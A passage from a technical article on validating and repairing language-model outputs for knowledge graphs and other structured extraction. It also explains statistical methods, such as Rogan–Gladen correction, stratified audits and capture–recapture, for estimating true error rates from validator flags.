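These failures did not show up in the validity scores. Gemma 2's validity was 1.00 with either one or two examples in the prompt, but its accuracy with one example was 0.32. Terdalkar and colleagues noticed that models tend to copy the repairs shown in the examples. Even the best result in the table is unimpressive, because a program that deleted one of the three links at random would have a validity of 1.00 and an accuracy of about 0.33. In one of its correct repairs, DeepSeek-R1 never considered in its written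 reasoning whether the medicine contained the ingredient.

Larger models have done better, but they still remove violations more often than they restore the original graph. In *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems*, Lin and Fierro (2025) built 348 test cases by planting single violations in graphs about buildings, a university and units of measurement. The best set-up, with the largest Llama 3.1 model, removed the violations in 91.4% of cases and restored the original graph in 58.6%. Some of the other repairs may also have been acceptable, since a graph can have more than one sensible correction.

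The gap was even wider for a logic solver, which removed the violations in 97.2% of cases on the building graphs but restored the original in only 32.6%. One reason is that it could not link an item to an unconnected entity elsewhere in the graph. In one example, a paper lacked enough qualified reviewers, and the solver made up a phone number for someone so that they would qualify, although the graph already contained two qualified reviewers. Adding an invented e7 when e5 already exists is the same mistake.

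A newer study shows most clearly that a repair can pass the checks without being correct. In *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair*, Lin, Fierro and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma-4-31B repair damaged graphs of two buildings. Only 6 of 960 runs ended with a rule still broken. But without access to documents about the building, the model's edits matched the edits that would undo the damage with an F1 score of only 0.488 to 0.663, depending on the building and the kind of damage.

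The paper also shows why the smallest repair can be wrong. In one example, a heating zone has lost its connection to the air-handling unit. Adding a single link would satisfy the rule, but the equipment list shows a box between them that controls the air flow, so the correct repair has to add the box and its connections.

Documents help with some of these cases. In one building, access to the documents raised the median F1 by 0.357 when the missing facts were ones that engineers write down, such as what a sensor measures. It lowered the median by 0.126 when the missing facts were links that exist mainly because the data format needs them. In one such case, a damper had lost the link to its connection point. Without documents, the model searched the graph for "Damper 14" and found the existing connection point. With documents, it searched for phrases from the documents, found nothing and created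 a new connection point.

For extracted data, the source text is the obvious document to give the repair model. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the repair model receives the validation report and the sources. When a record lacked the dataset used to train a model, the repair model added it from the sources. The loop stops when the validator finds no new problems. In the Norvik example, this method would probably link r3 to the sensor, but nothing would prompt the repair model to check the reversed acquisition in r1, because r1 has no flag.

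### Asking again

Sending the same prompt again often doesn't help. At temperature zero, a setting that removes random variation, a model gives the same reply to the same input (*Hybrid AI Patterns*, 2026). The paper recommends telling the model what was wrong, limiting the number of retries and stopping if the model repeats itself. A person or a stronger model can then take over.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends a message that gives the location of the fault, what the validator found and what it expected. For r3, the message could identify e7 as the current target and e5 as the only entity of the permitted class. Prose with the same information worked nearly as well as named JSON fields. Extra attempts were more useful when the model received new information. With the plain error message, results stayed flat between four and eight calls, but with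 structured feedback one model, Llama, kept improving up to six.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) found that in search tasks where models sometimes made invalid requests, retrying without showing the model the error worked better than showing it, because models often repeated the invalid request after seeing what was wrong with it. Retrying this way requires some randomness in generation, or the model will produce the same output.

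If the flag is wrong, a retry can damage a correct answer. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* measured this risk on questions about the protein database UniProt, where most flags fell on correct answers. After a flag, the model continued its conversation with the same tools and had one chance to answer again. It received either a message naming the broken rule and the part of the query that broke it, or the generic request "Please re-check your answer."

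| Source of the flag | Message | Flagged wrong answers fixed | Flagged correct answers corrupted | Net change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | Specific | 28.3% (28) | 1.0% (5) | +23 |
| Curated ontology | Generic | 20.2% (20) | 0.2% (1) | +19 |
| Language model as judge | Judge's reason | 19% (40) | 18% (83) | −43 |

(The counts for the generic request and the percentages for the judge follow from the paper's other figures.)

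The specific message fixed a larger share of wrong answers than the generic request, but it also corrupted more correct ones, and the net difference was 4 out of nearly 600 flagged answers. With all seven models weighted equally, the specific message was ahead by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 3.1. The study therefore did not establish any gain in accuracy over the generic request, though it can't rule out a small one.

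Whether retries help overall depends on three quantities:

net gain per flag = p × f − (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of flags that fall on wrong answers, f is the share of those answers that a retry fixes, and c is the share of flagged correct answers that a retry corrupts. For the curated ontology with the specific message, p was only 0.17, but c was so low that retries still produced a net gain of about 4 correct answers per 100 flags. The judge's flags were right more often, with a p of 0.31, but its c was about 0.18, and retries produced a net loss of about 6 correct answers per 100 flags.

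A likely reason is that a judge gives an argument against the answer, and the model changes its answer in response. A flag for an undeclared term gives the model less reason to change a result it has just retrieved from the database. The study did not test this explanation, and the problem also occurred with ontology checks. One of the ontologies that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote flagged only 3.2% of correct answers. Among the answers it flagged, however, retries fixed 11.4% of the wrong ones and corrupted 24.2% of the correct ones.

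The benefit also varied between databases. In the set-up the researchers considered most practical, retries raised accuracy on UniProt by 1.0 point across the seven models but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on a company's graph by 3.8 points. A retry after a flag from the curated ontology typically used about 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds. Developers should measure c on outputs known to be correct before relying on retries.

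Errors that a check doesn't flag never reach the retry stage. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models each attempted 72 programming tasks. A visible check accepted 54 first answers from one model and 49 from the other, but 17 of the 54 and 9 of the 49 failed the final grading.

### Rules in the prompt and later review

A developer can also try to prevent errors by putting rules in the prompt. Rahmanian and colleagues turned their catalogue of errors in class diagrams into instructions, such as to quote the text that supports each class and not to invent data types. They tested three small open models based on Qwen3 on 13 cases with reference diagrams. In a further condition, the model then checked for differences between its written reasoning and the code for the diagram. The table gives the mean F1 score in percent for classes, attributes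 and relationships combined.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | Rules and later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

The rules raised the mean score by 4.0 points across the three models. The review lowered the score by 1.0 and 1.3 points for two models and raised it by 0.8 for the third, so the review had no consistent benefit.

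The two steps targeted different errors, so this does not show that prevention is generally better than review. The rules in the prompt covered the requirements and the reasoning, while the review only compared the reasoning with the diagram. If a model's reasoning includes a Supplier class that the requirements never mention, and the diagram omits it, a consistency review would add the invented class to the diagram.

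Repairs of class diagrams also work best on faults that a program can find from structure alone. In *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*, Liang, Liang and Wang (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 on three software designs. The repairs fixed every unused class and every circular dependency, but only 46% of the problems with relationships between classes. A model can remove the flag on an unused class by deleting the class, but it has to understand the requirements to choose the right relationship.

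### Merging several outputs

Instead of repairing one output, a program can combine several. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, call their version of this method AbsCon. It has three steps:

1. The model writes ten graphs from the same prompt, with some randomness.
2. A program matches the entities and relationships across the graphs and gives each a probability, which is the share of graphs that contain it.
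3. A solver chooses the most probable combination that satisfies every rule.

For each item a, the variable x is 1 if the solver keeps the item and 0 if it does not. The solver maximises this sum over all items:

Σ [xₐ log P(a) + (1 − xₐ) log(1 − P(a))]

If the solver drops an entity, it must also drop every relationship that uses it, so the result cannot contain a dangling endpoint.

Suppose that seven of ten outputs list Halden Labs as the maker of the H2 sensor and six list Norvik, with three listing both. A majority vote on each relationship would keep both. If a rule allows at most one maker per product, the solver keeps only Halden Labs, which scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Keeping only Norvik scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and keeping neither scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. (Maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising these products.)

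Chen and colleagues tested the method on flowcharts, hierarchies of concepts and small programs that answer questions about pictures. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. Consistency is the share of graphs that meet every rule or, for programs, the share that run without an error. Quality is the F1 score or, for programs, the share of correct answers.

| Task | Measure | One output | Majority vote | AbsCon |
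|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowcharts | Consistency | 96.6% | 71.5% | 99.1% |
| Flowcharts | Quality | 79.1% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| Hierarchies | Consistency | 83.0% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Hierarchies | Quality | 69.7% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| Programs | Consistency | 71.3% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Programs | Quality | 65.3% | 51.7% | 81.3% |

Majority voting reduced quality on all three tasks. On flowcharts and hierarchies, the relationships it kept were more often right than those in a single output, but it left out more of the correct ones. On programs, more of its results ran without an error, but fewer gave the right answer. AbsCon improved quality most where single outputs often broke the rules, and by less than a point on flowcharts, where they rarely did.

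Comparing AbsCon with a single output favors AbsCon, which uses ten. For programs, Chen and colleagues also tried running all ten candidates, discarding those that crashed and taking a vote on the answers. This simpler method got 80.3% right with GPT-4o, only one point less than AbsCon. In tests with two Llama models, five to eight candidates gave most of the benefit. With the smaller model, quality fell slightly on two tasks as the number of candidates grew, perhaps because the model kept repeating the same mistakes.

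AbsCon cannot correct a mistake that most candidates share and no rule forbids. All of GPT-4o's merged programs ran, but 18.7% gave a wrong answer. If seven of ten candidates swapped the buyer and the target in the Norvik acquisition, AbsCon would keep the swapped version.

### Pass rates after retries and repairs

If a program retries until the output passes, the final pass rate is 100% by construction. It would be 100% for a model that always passes at the first attempt and for one that usually needs ten. A limit on the number of attempts changes this less than one might expect. If each attempt passes with probability q, independently of the others, the share of outputs that pass within k attempts is:

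final pass rate = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a model that passes the checks half the time would have a 94% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, and one that passes 90% of the time would have a 99.99% chance. They are not independent, because a document that causes one failure is likely to cause another.

Verma avoided this loss of information by recording every attempt. Each run had three steps, so a run without failures took three attempts. On the Wikipedia questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. A report on the final outputs alone would hide most of this difference and the extra computation it involved. Failure rates over all attempts also have a weakness, because one difficult question can add several failures. The first-attempt pass rate avoids this by counting each output once.

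Repairs and deletions distort the figures in the same way. After the two rounds of deletion described above, the Norvik output has no flags but only three of its original eight items. Rejected outputs can disappear from the figures. If a program discards 5 of 100 documents because no attempt passed, all 95 stored outputs pass, and the 5 missing documents are probably among the hardest.

A useful log keeps the first output and all its flags, the number of attempts, the messages sent to the model, and every item that a repair changed or deleted. It also records the documents the program gave up on. For Norvik, a developer could then report three flags on eight items at the first attempt and no flags on three items at the end.

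The flags from the first attempt are also worth keeping because an inconsistent output is more likely to contain other errors, as in the causal puzzles that Sun and colleagues studied. A retry might make the output consistent without correcting the answer. If the program then overwrote the first attempt, reviewers couldn't tell which answers to check first.

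## Turning flag counts into reliability figures

The simplest way to turn a log of flags into one number is to subtract the flagged share from 1:

reliability = 1 − flagged items / all items

The validator flagged three of the eight items in the first Norvik output, so this formula gives 5/8, or 62.5%. Only four items are right, because r1 has no flag but records the acquisition backwards. The formula assumes that every item without a flag is right and that every flagged item is wrong.

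### Published figures based on flags

Wesslund and colleagues used the shares of flagged items to measure the quality of the data from their annual reports. Subtracting those shares from 1 makes the subjects in Volvo's report 35% reliable after a string search and 98% reliable after a language model reviews the names that the search missed, although the extracted subjects are the same in both cases. The rates that Acharya and colleagues published would likewise give a single extraction run a reliability of anywhere from 92.3% to 99.4%, depending on the similarity threshold and on whether tables and figures count.

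*A Tale of Two Graphs* reports in an appendix that 2.4% of its 6,014 extracted relationships were "anomalous". This includes relationships with no basis in the evidence, those implied but not stated in the evidence (1.48% of the total), and those with a distorted direction or meaning (0.27%). In one of the distorted relationships, the model had swapped cause and effect. The 2.4% figure is more informative than a validator's flag count because it concerns content. However, the paper does not state who or what judged the relationships, or how often that judge was wrong. The figure also does not count relationships that the model failed to extract.

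### What the flag rate depends on

The flag rate F depends on the share of wrong items p, the catch rate C and the false-alarm rate A:

F = p × C + (1 − p) × A

If C is 1 and A is 0, F equals p and the subtraction gives the true accuracy. Otherwise, it does so only when missed errors and false alarms happen to be equal in number. They were nearly equal with the curated UniProt ontology, which flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of correct ones. With 15.5% of answers wrong, it flags 17.1% of all answers, so the "reliability" is 82.9%, close to the true accuracy of 84.5%. The table shows what would happen if the models' accuracy changed and the two rates stayed the same.

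| True accuracy | 1 − flagged share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 83.2% |
| 84.5% | 82.9% |
| 40% | 81.9% |
| 0% | 81.1% |

A developer who tracked this number from month to month would barely notice if every answer became wrong.

### Fields, relationships and documents

The result also depends on what the developer counts. If each flag in the Norvik output belongs to one field (the class of e2, the name of e4 and the target of r3), the same three flags give five different figures:

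| Unit | Flagged | Total | 1 − flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 3 | 28 | 89% |
| Relationship | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Item | 3 | 8 | 63% |
| Entity | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| Document | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Accuracy has the same problem, so *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports both field accuracy, the share of all fields that are right, and document accuracy, the share of documents in which every field is right. Field accuracy suits a user who looks up single values, but a company that pays invoices automatically needs document accuracy, because one wrong amount makes the payment wrong.

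Counting outputs that fail validation can change the figure even more. In the ExtractBench study, Ferguson and colleagues found that models got 72.9% of fields right when their output was valid. When fields in invalid outputs counted as wrong, the share fell to 4.6%, or 844 of 18,516. Much of this drop came from the company filings, which made up 84% of the fields and for which no model produced valid output. Without the filings, the share would be 844 of 3,018, or 28%. The 72.9% may matter most to a developer who can rerun failed documents, while the figures that include failures are more useful to one who needs every document processed.

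Long lists have a similar effect. In the same study, 27 of 30 outputs for sports results were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The scoring treated a whole list of athletes as one field, so a list could fail because of small differences in structure even when most of its values were right.

A reliability calculation also has to account for items that a check cannot test. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, 1,027 of the 4,410 answers contained no query that the checks could test. The study excludes these answers. Counting them as passed would raise the curated ontology's figure from 82.9% to 86.9%. The study counts "unknown" verdicts as unflagged but reports their share separately, so readers can redo the calculation.

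### Repeated items

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of relationships between organisations that develop or use AI. A language model extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents. Rows repeat because the model read every document twice and many documents covered the same deal. After the researchers merged variant names and dropped rarely mentioned organisations, 92,197 rows remained. Counting each type of relationship between the same two organisations only once a month reduced these to 37,472, so each relationship counted this way had about 2.5 rows on average.

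If the model misreads a deal that fifty articles describe, the error rate per row counts the mistake up to fifty times, while the rate per distinct relationship counts it once. The rate per row suits a user who opens individual records, and the rate per distinct relationship suits one who counts deals. Repetition can also lower an error rate. Born and colleagues open their study of medical codes with the figure that 20–55% of the distinct codes generated were invalid, but when repeats are counted, only 11–19% were.

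### From one relationship to a whole document

A low fault rate per relationship can still leave most documents with a fault. If each relationship has a fault with probability q, independently of the others, the share of documents with m relationships and no faults is:

clean documents = (1 − q)ᵐ

With a 2% fault rate and 40 relationships per document, the share of documents with no faults would be 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. The graphs in *A Tale of Two Graphs* had about 60 relationships each, so at the paper's anomaly rate of 2.4%, only 23% of them would be free of anomalies.

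Real faults are rarely independent, because a badly scanned document may produce many and a clear one none. If each document has 40 relationships and 2% of relationships are faulty, the average is 0.8 faults per document. With that average, 20% of documents would be clean if none had more than one fault, and 98% would be clean if all the faults were in documents where every relationship was wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.1 between faults in the same document, a common statistical model (the beta-binomial) predicts that 73% would be clean. A developer who needs the share of clean documents should therefore count them instead of calculating the share from the fault rate per relationship.

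### No flags in 300 documents

If a developer tests 300 documents and sees no flags, the true flag rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent documents is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

This limits the flag rate, but the share of faulty documents can be higher. If the check catches only a quarter of faulty documents, a flag rate of 1% is compatible with up to 4% being faulty. If nobody has measured the catch rate, the flag rate puts no upper limit on the share of faulty documents. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which a language model acting as judge flagged nothing, and concludes that a 0% flag rate puts no bound on the true error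 rate without independent human data.

### An audit of 50 rows

Cen and colleagues checked their dataset by hand. They drew 50 rows at random and compared five fields with the linked source: the article title, the two names, the type of relationship and its status. All five were right in 45 rows, or 90%. The usual textbook interval for a share, called the Wald interval, adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) strongly discourages it for shares near 0 or 1, which are the shares one hopes to find in an audit. The Wilson interval works better there:

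(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the share in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a share of 45 out of 50, the interval runs from 79% to 96%.

The other five rows were not all errors, however. Two linked to pages that no longer loaded, one page had changed since the program saved it, and one was in Russian, which the reviewer could not verify. Only one row was definitely wrong. It listed an investment in a start-up as proposed, although the article described a completed funding round. Among the 46 rows that the reviewers could check, 45 were right, or 97.8%, with a Wilson interval of 89% to 99.6%. (The Wald interval would run from 94% to 102%, which is impossible.)

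Both figures are defensible if the audit states how it treats the four unverified rows. Counting them as wrong is too harsh, since the text the model quoted from the changed page still appears on other pages of the site. Leaving them out assumes they are as accurate as the rest, which nobody can confirm.

The audit also left out each row's label for the direction of the relationship. Reviewers checked five other fields, so a row that reversed an acquisition, as r1 does, could have passed. An accuracy figure should come with a list of the fields that reviewers compared, because readers will otherwise assume that it covers all of them.

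### Clustered faults

The intervals above treat every item as independent. When several items come from the same document, they carry less information, because a reviewer who has found one fault in a document can expect to find more. The effective sample size is:

effective size = number of relationships / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

As before, m is the number of relationships per document, and ρ is the correlation between faults in the same document. With 40 relationships per document and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 4.9, so 4,000 relationships from 100 documents give about as much information as 816 independent ones. If 2% have faults, the Wilson interval widens from 1.6–2.5% to 1.2–3.2%.

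Checking more relationships in each document adds little information. With this correlation, even a thousand relationships from one document provide less information than 10 independent ones. Taking 10 relationships from each of 400 documents instead of 40 from each of 100 would raise the effective sample size from 816 to about 2,100 with the same number of judgements.

But opening a new document takes time. According to *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026), studies of knowledge graphs have found that drawing each fact independently usually takes more work than drawing facts in groups. One compromise is to draw groups with probability proportional to their size and review at most a fixed number of facts in each, so that no large group takes up most of the reviewers' time.

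### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are known, a developer can work backwards from the flag rate to the share of wrong items. Solving the equation for F gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (F − A) / (C − A)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way for language models that judge other models' answers. Papers on the subject usually write it in terms of sensitivity (the catch rate) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the check does better than guessing, so C must be larger than A.

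Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong items, flags 5% of correct ones and flags 11% of a batch. The formula gives (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), so 8% of the items are wrong. Treating every flagged item as wrong and every other item as correct would have given 11%.

The curated UniProt ontology barely meets the condition, since its C and A differ by only 2.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.021 multiplies every error in the flag rate by almost 48:

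| Flag rate | Implied share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 16.0% | −38% |
| 17.1% | 15.5% |
| 17.5% | 33% |
| 18.0% | 57% |

In a sample of 3,383 answers, chance alone can move the flag rate by about 1.3 points in either direction, which moves the estimated share of wrong answers by about 60 points. Estimating that share to within 5 points would take almost 500,000 answers, even if C and A were known exactly. Both are uncertain, and if the false-alarm rate were 17.3% instead of 16.8%, the observed flag rate would imply that an impossible −11% of the answers were wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the difference between C and A is small. For the language model judge in the UniProt study, that difference was 24.1 points, so the same sample would give an estimate within about 6 points, before allowing for uncertainty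 in the judge's two rates.

C and A are estimated from a sample of human-labelled items, so the interval should include the uncertainty in those estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval and a method for dividing the labelling between correct and wrong items that narrows the interval. The division matters because an error in A affects the reliability estimate in proportion to the share of correct items, while an error in C affects it in proportion to the share of wrong ones. When 15.5% of the items are wrong, an error in A has more than five times the effect of an equal error in C.

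*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles clustering as well. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 others. To get an interval, the researchers repeated the following steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and calculate the share of pairs that the model called similar.
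2. Draw new values for the model's two rates, within the range that 70 and 94 labelled pairs allow.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to these values.

The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole papers keeps related pairs together, so the interval accounts for clustering without a separate estimate of the correlation.

Even a good interval depends on rates that fit the new data. The AI reviewers study assumes that GPT-5.4's two rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs. Rates from planted faults would be a poor substitute. The curated ontology's rates in that test were 60.1% and 15.0%. Combined with its flag rate of 17.1% on real answers, they would imply that 4.7% of those answers were wrong, less than a third of the true share.

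The catch rate must also use the same unit as the flag rate. *Catching One in Five* had a catch rate of about 0.2 for patterns of error, but a flag rate for single turns of a conversation. It estimates that the true error rate could be three to six times the reported one, but because of this mismatch it presents that estimate only as an illustration of scale.

### Bayes' rule for a single item

A user who looks at one item wants to know how far a passed check should change their opinion of it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an item is wrong although it passed:

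P(wrong | passed) = p(1 − C) / (p(1 − C) + (1 − p)(1 − A))

If 20% of answers are wrong before the check, the curated ontology's rates give a numerator of 0.2 × 0.811 = 0.162 and a denominator of 0.162 + 0.8 × 0.832 = 0.828. Passing the check therefore lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 19.6%, while a flag raises it only to 22.0%. An answer would have to pass 32 such checks, all independent of one another, to bring the chance of an error below 10%.

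With a better check, the one for references in Italian tax judgments, a pass lowered the chance of a fabrication from 11.7% to 0.9%.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged items

The most direct way to learn how many items are wrong is to have people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged items against the source. Reviewing only flagged items shows how many flags are right, but not how many errors the check missed.

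If few items have flags, a simple random sample will contain hardly any of them. Reviewers can instead draw a separate sample from each group, or stratum, and weight the results:

share wrong = flagged share × share wrong among flagged + unflagged share × share wrong among unflagged

*Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) reports an audit of graphs built with GPT-5, which an automatic test had checked for particular facts. The researchers took 32 relationships from successful checks and 32 from failed ones, and compared their elements by hand with the cited passages. In the successful group, the passage fully supported 91.7% of elements and none were invented. In the failed group, it fully supported 80.2%, and 4.2% were invented. The average of the two groups, 86%, would describe the whole graph only if half of all checks had failed. If 90% had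 succeeded, the weighted figure would be about 91%.

These shares also count elements, not relationships. They are consistent with 96 elements per group, three for each of 32 relationships. The 8 faulty elements in the successful group could therefore belong to as few as 3 relationships or as many as 8, so between 75% and 91% of that group's relationships would be fully supported.

Estimating a low error rate precisely takes a large sample. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which deals with audits under an EU law on online platforms, aims to estimate a share to within 20% of its value, with 95% probability. For a simple random sample, this requires about 96 × (1 − p) / p items, where p is the share being estimated. If 10% of items are wrong, reviewers need to check about 860 for a 95% chance that their estimate falls between 8% and 12%. If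 2% are wrong, they need to check about 4,700. Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately can reduce these numbers if errors are concentrated among the flagged items. It would not help with the curated UniProt ontology, because 17% of its flagged answers and 15% of its unflagged ones were wrong.

*FIRME* (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026) reports both automatic measures and a human audit of a system at the investment company Vanguard that records which products and topics interest the company's investors. The automatic measures check whether extracted content has a basis in the source. In the separate audit, people examined 300 of the system's outputs. The evidence was valid for 293 of them, or 97.7%, with a Wilson interval of 95% to 99%. Like the supply-chain audit, this one started from items the system had produced, so it could not reveal interests the system had missed.

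### Prediction-powered inference

An audit covers few items and a check covers all of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The version in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* can be written as:

share wrong = share wrong in the audit + λ × (flag rate in the full set − flag rate in the audit)

Suppose reviewers check 200 random relationships and find 6% wrong. The validator flags 7% of these 200 but 5% of the full set, so by chance the sample contains slightly too many flagged relationships. With λ at 0.5, the estimated error rate falls to 6% + 0.5 × (5% − 7%) = 5%.

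The factor λ determines how much weight the flags get, and it is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the flags are unrelated to errors, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is nearly the same as one from the audit alone. A bad check therefore does little harm here, but it makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate useless.

When the full set is much larger than the audit, the best λ is the difference between the share of wrong items among flagged and unflagged ones. The saving depends on the correlation r between flags and errors, because the audit needs only 1 − r² times as many items for the same precision. For three checks from earlier sections, this gives:

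| Check | Best λ | Audit size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Curated UniProt ontology | 0.02 | 100% |
| Language model judge on UniProt | 0.20 | 95% |
| Legal reference checker | 0.80 | 28% |

The legal checker would save reviewers almost three quarters of their work. The judge would save only 5%, although it was the best of the three checks compared on the UniProt answers.

The one advantage of the Rogan–Gladen formula is that a developer can measure a check's two rates once and use them for several models, if the rates are the same for every model. That assumption is often doubtful. The validator for reports on cyberattacks, for example, raised far more false alarms on the output of small models than on that of large ones. Prediction-powered inference does not depend on the assumption, but it needs a new audit for each model.

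### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them and counting how many of a second catch have marks. The same calculation can estimate how many errors two checks have missed. If one check finds a errors, another finds b, and m errors appear in both sets, the estimated total is:

total errors = a × b / m

Suppose a validator finds 60 errors and a grounding check finds 40, with 20 errors found by both. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120 errors. The checks have found 80 different errors, so about 40 remain. People have to confirm every flag before this calculation, because false alarms would distort the count.

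The formula assumes that an error missed by one check is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. The Norvik output breaks this assumption. The validator finds errors in e2, e4 and r3, and the string search finds only e4, so the estimated total is 3 × 1 / 1 = 3. This suggests that the checks found every error, but both missed r1. If a larger set contained 200 reversed acquisitions that neither check could detect, the estimate would stay at 120 when the real total was 320.

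The estimate should therefore be treated as a minimum when the checks have similar weaknesses. Two structural validators, or two language models with the same prompt, are a poor pair because both can miss the same items, as happened in the study of loan conditions. A person who reads some of the documents without seeing the flags is a better second check.

### A worked report

Suppose a company runs the Norvik extraction on 2,020 news articles. The model returns usable output for 2,000 of them, with 80,000 relationships in total. On the first attempt, the validator flags 4,800 relationships (6%), and 780 articles have no flags. The company counts flags on first attempts because retrying until every output passed would make the pass rate 100%.

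Reviewers then compare 100 random flagged relationships and 300 random unflagged ones with the articles, including the direction of each relationship. They find 70 errors in the flagged group and 15 in the unflagged group. The weighted share of wrong relationships is:

0.06 × 70/100 + 0.94 × 15/300 = 8.9%

Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be 21% (85 errors in 400 relationships). Clustering has little effect because the sample is spread thinly over 2,000 articles. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a range of 7% to 12%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, so reviewing more unflagged relationships would reduce it most.

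To measure omissions, other reviewers read 60 random articles without seeing the output and list every relationship the model should have extracted. The output is missing 250 of the 2,500 relationships they list. With a correlation of 0.1 between relationships within the same article, the 2,500 are equivalent to about 490 independent relationships.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
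| Articles without usable output | 1.0% (20 of 2,020) | None, full count |
| Relationships without a flag | 94.0% (75,200 of 80,000) | None, full count |
| Articles without a flag | 39.0% (780 of 2,000) | None, full count |
| Extracted relationships that match the article | 91.1% | 88% to 93% |
| Relationships missing from the output | 10.0% | 8% to 13% |

The full counts need no interval as a description of this batch, but they would need one as a forecast for the next.

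The audit also measures the validator, which caught 47% of the wrong relationships and flagged 2% of the correct ones. Those rates are far enough apart that the company could use the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate the next batch's error rate from its flags alone. The company would need a new audit after a change of model, prompt or type of article, because any of these can change both rates.
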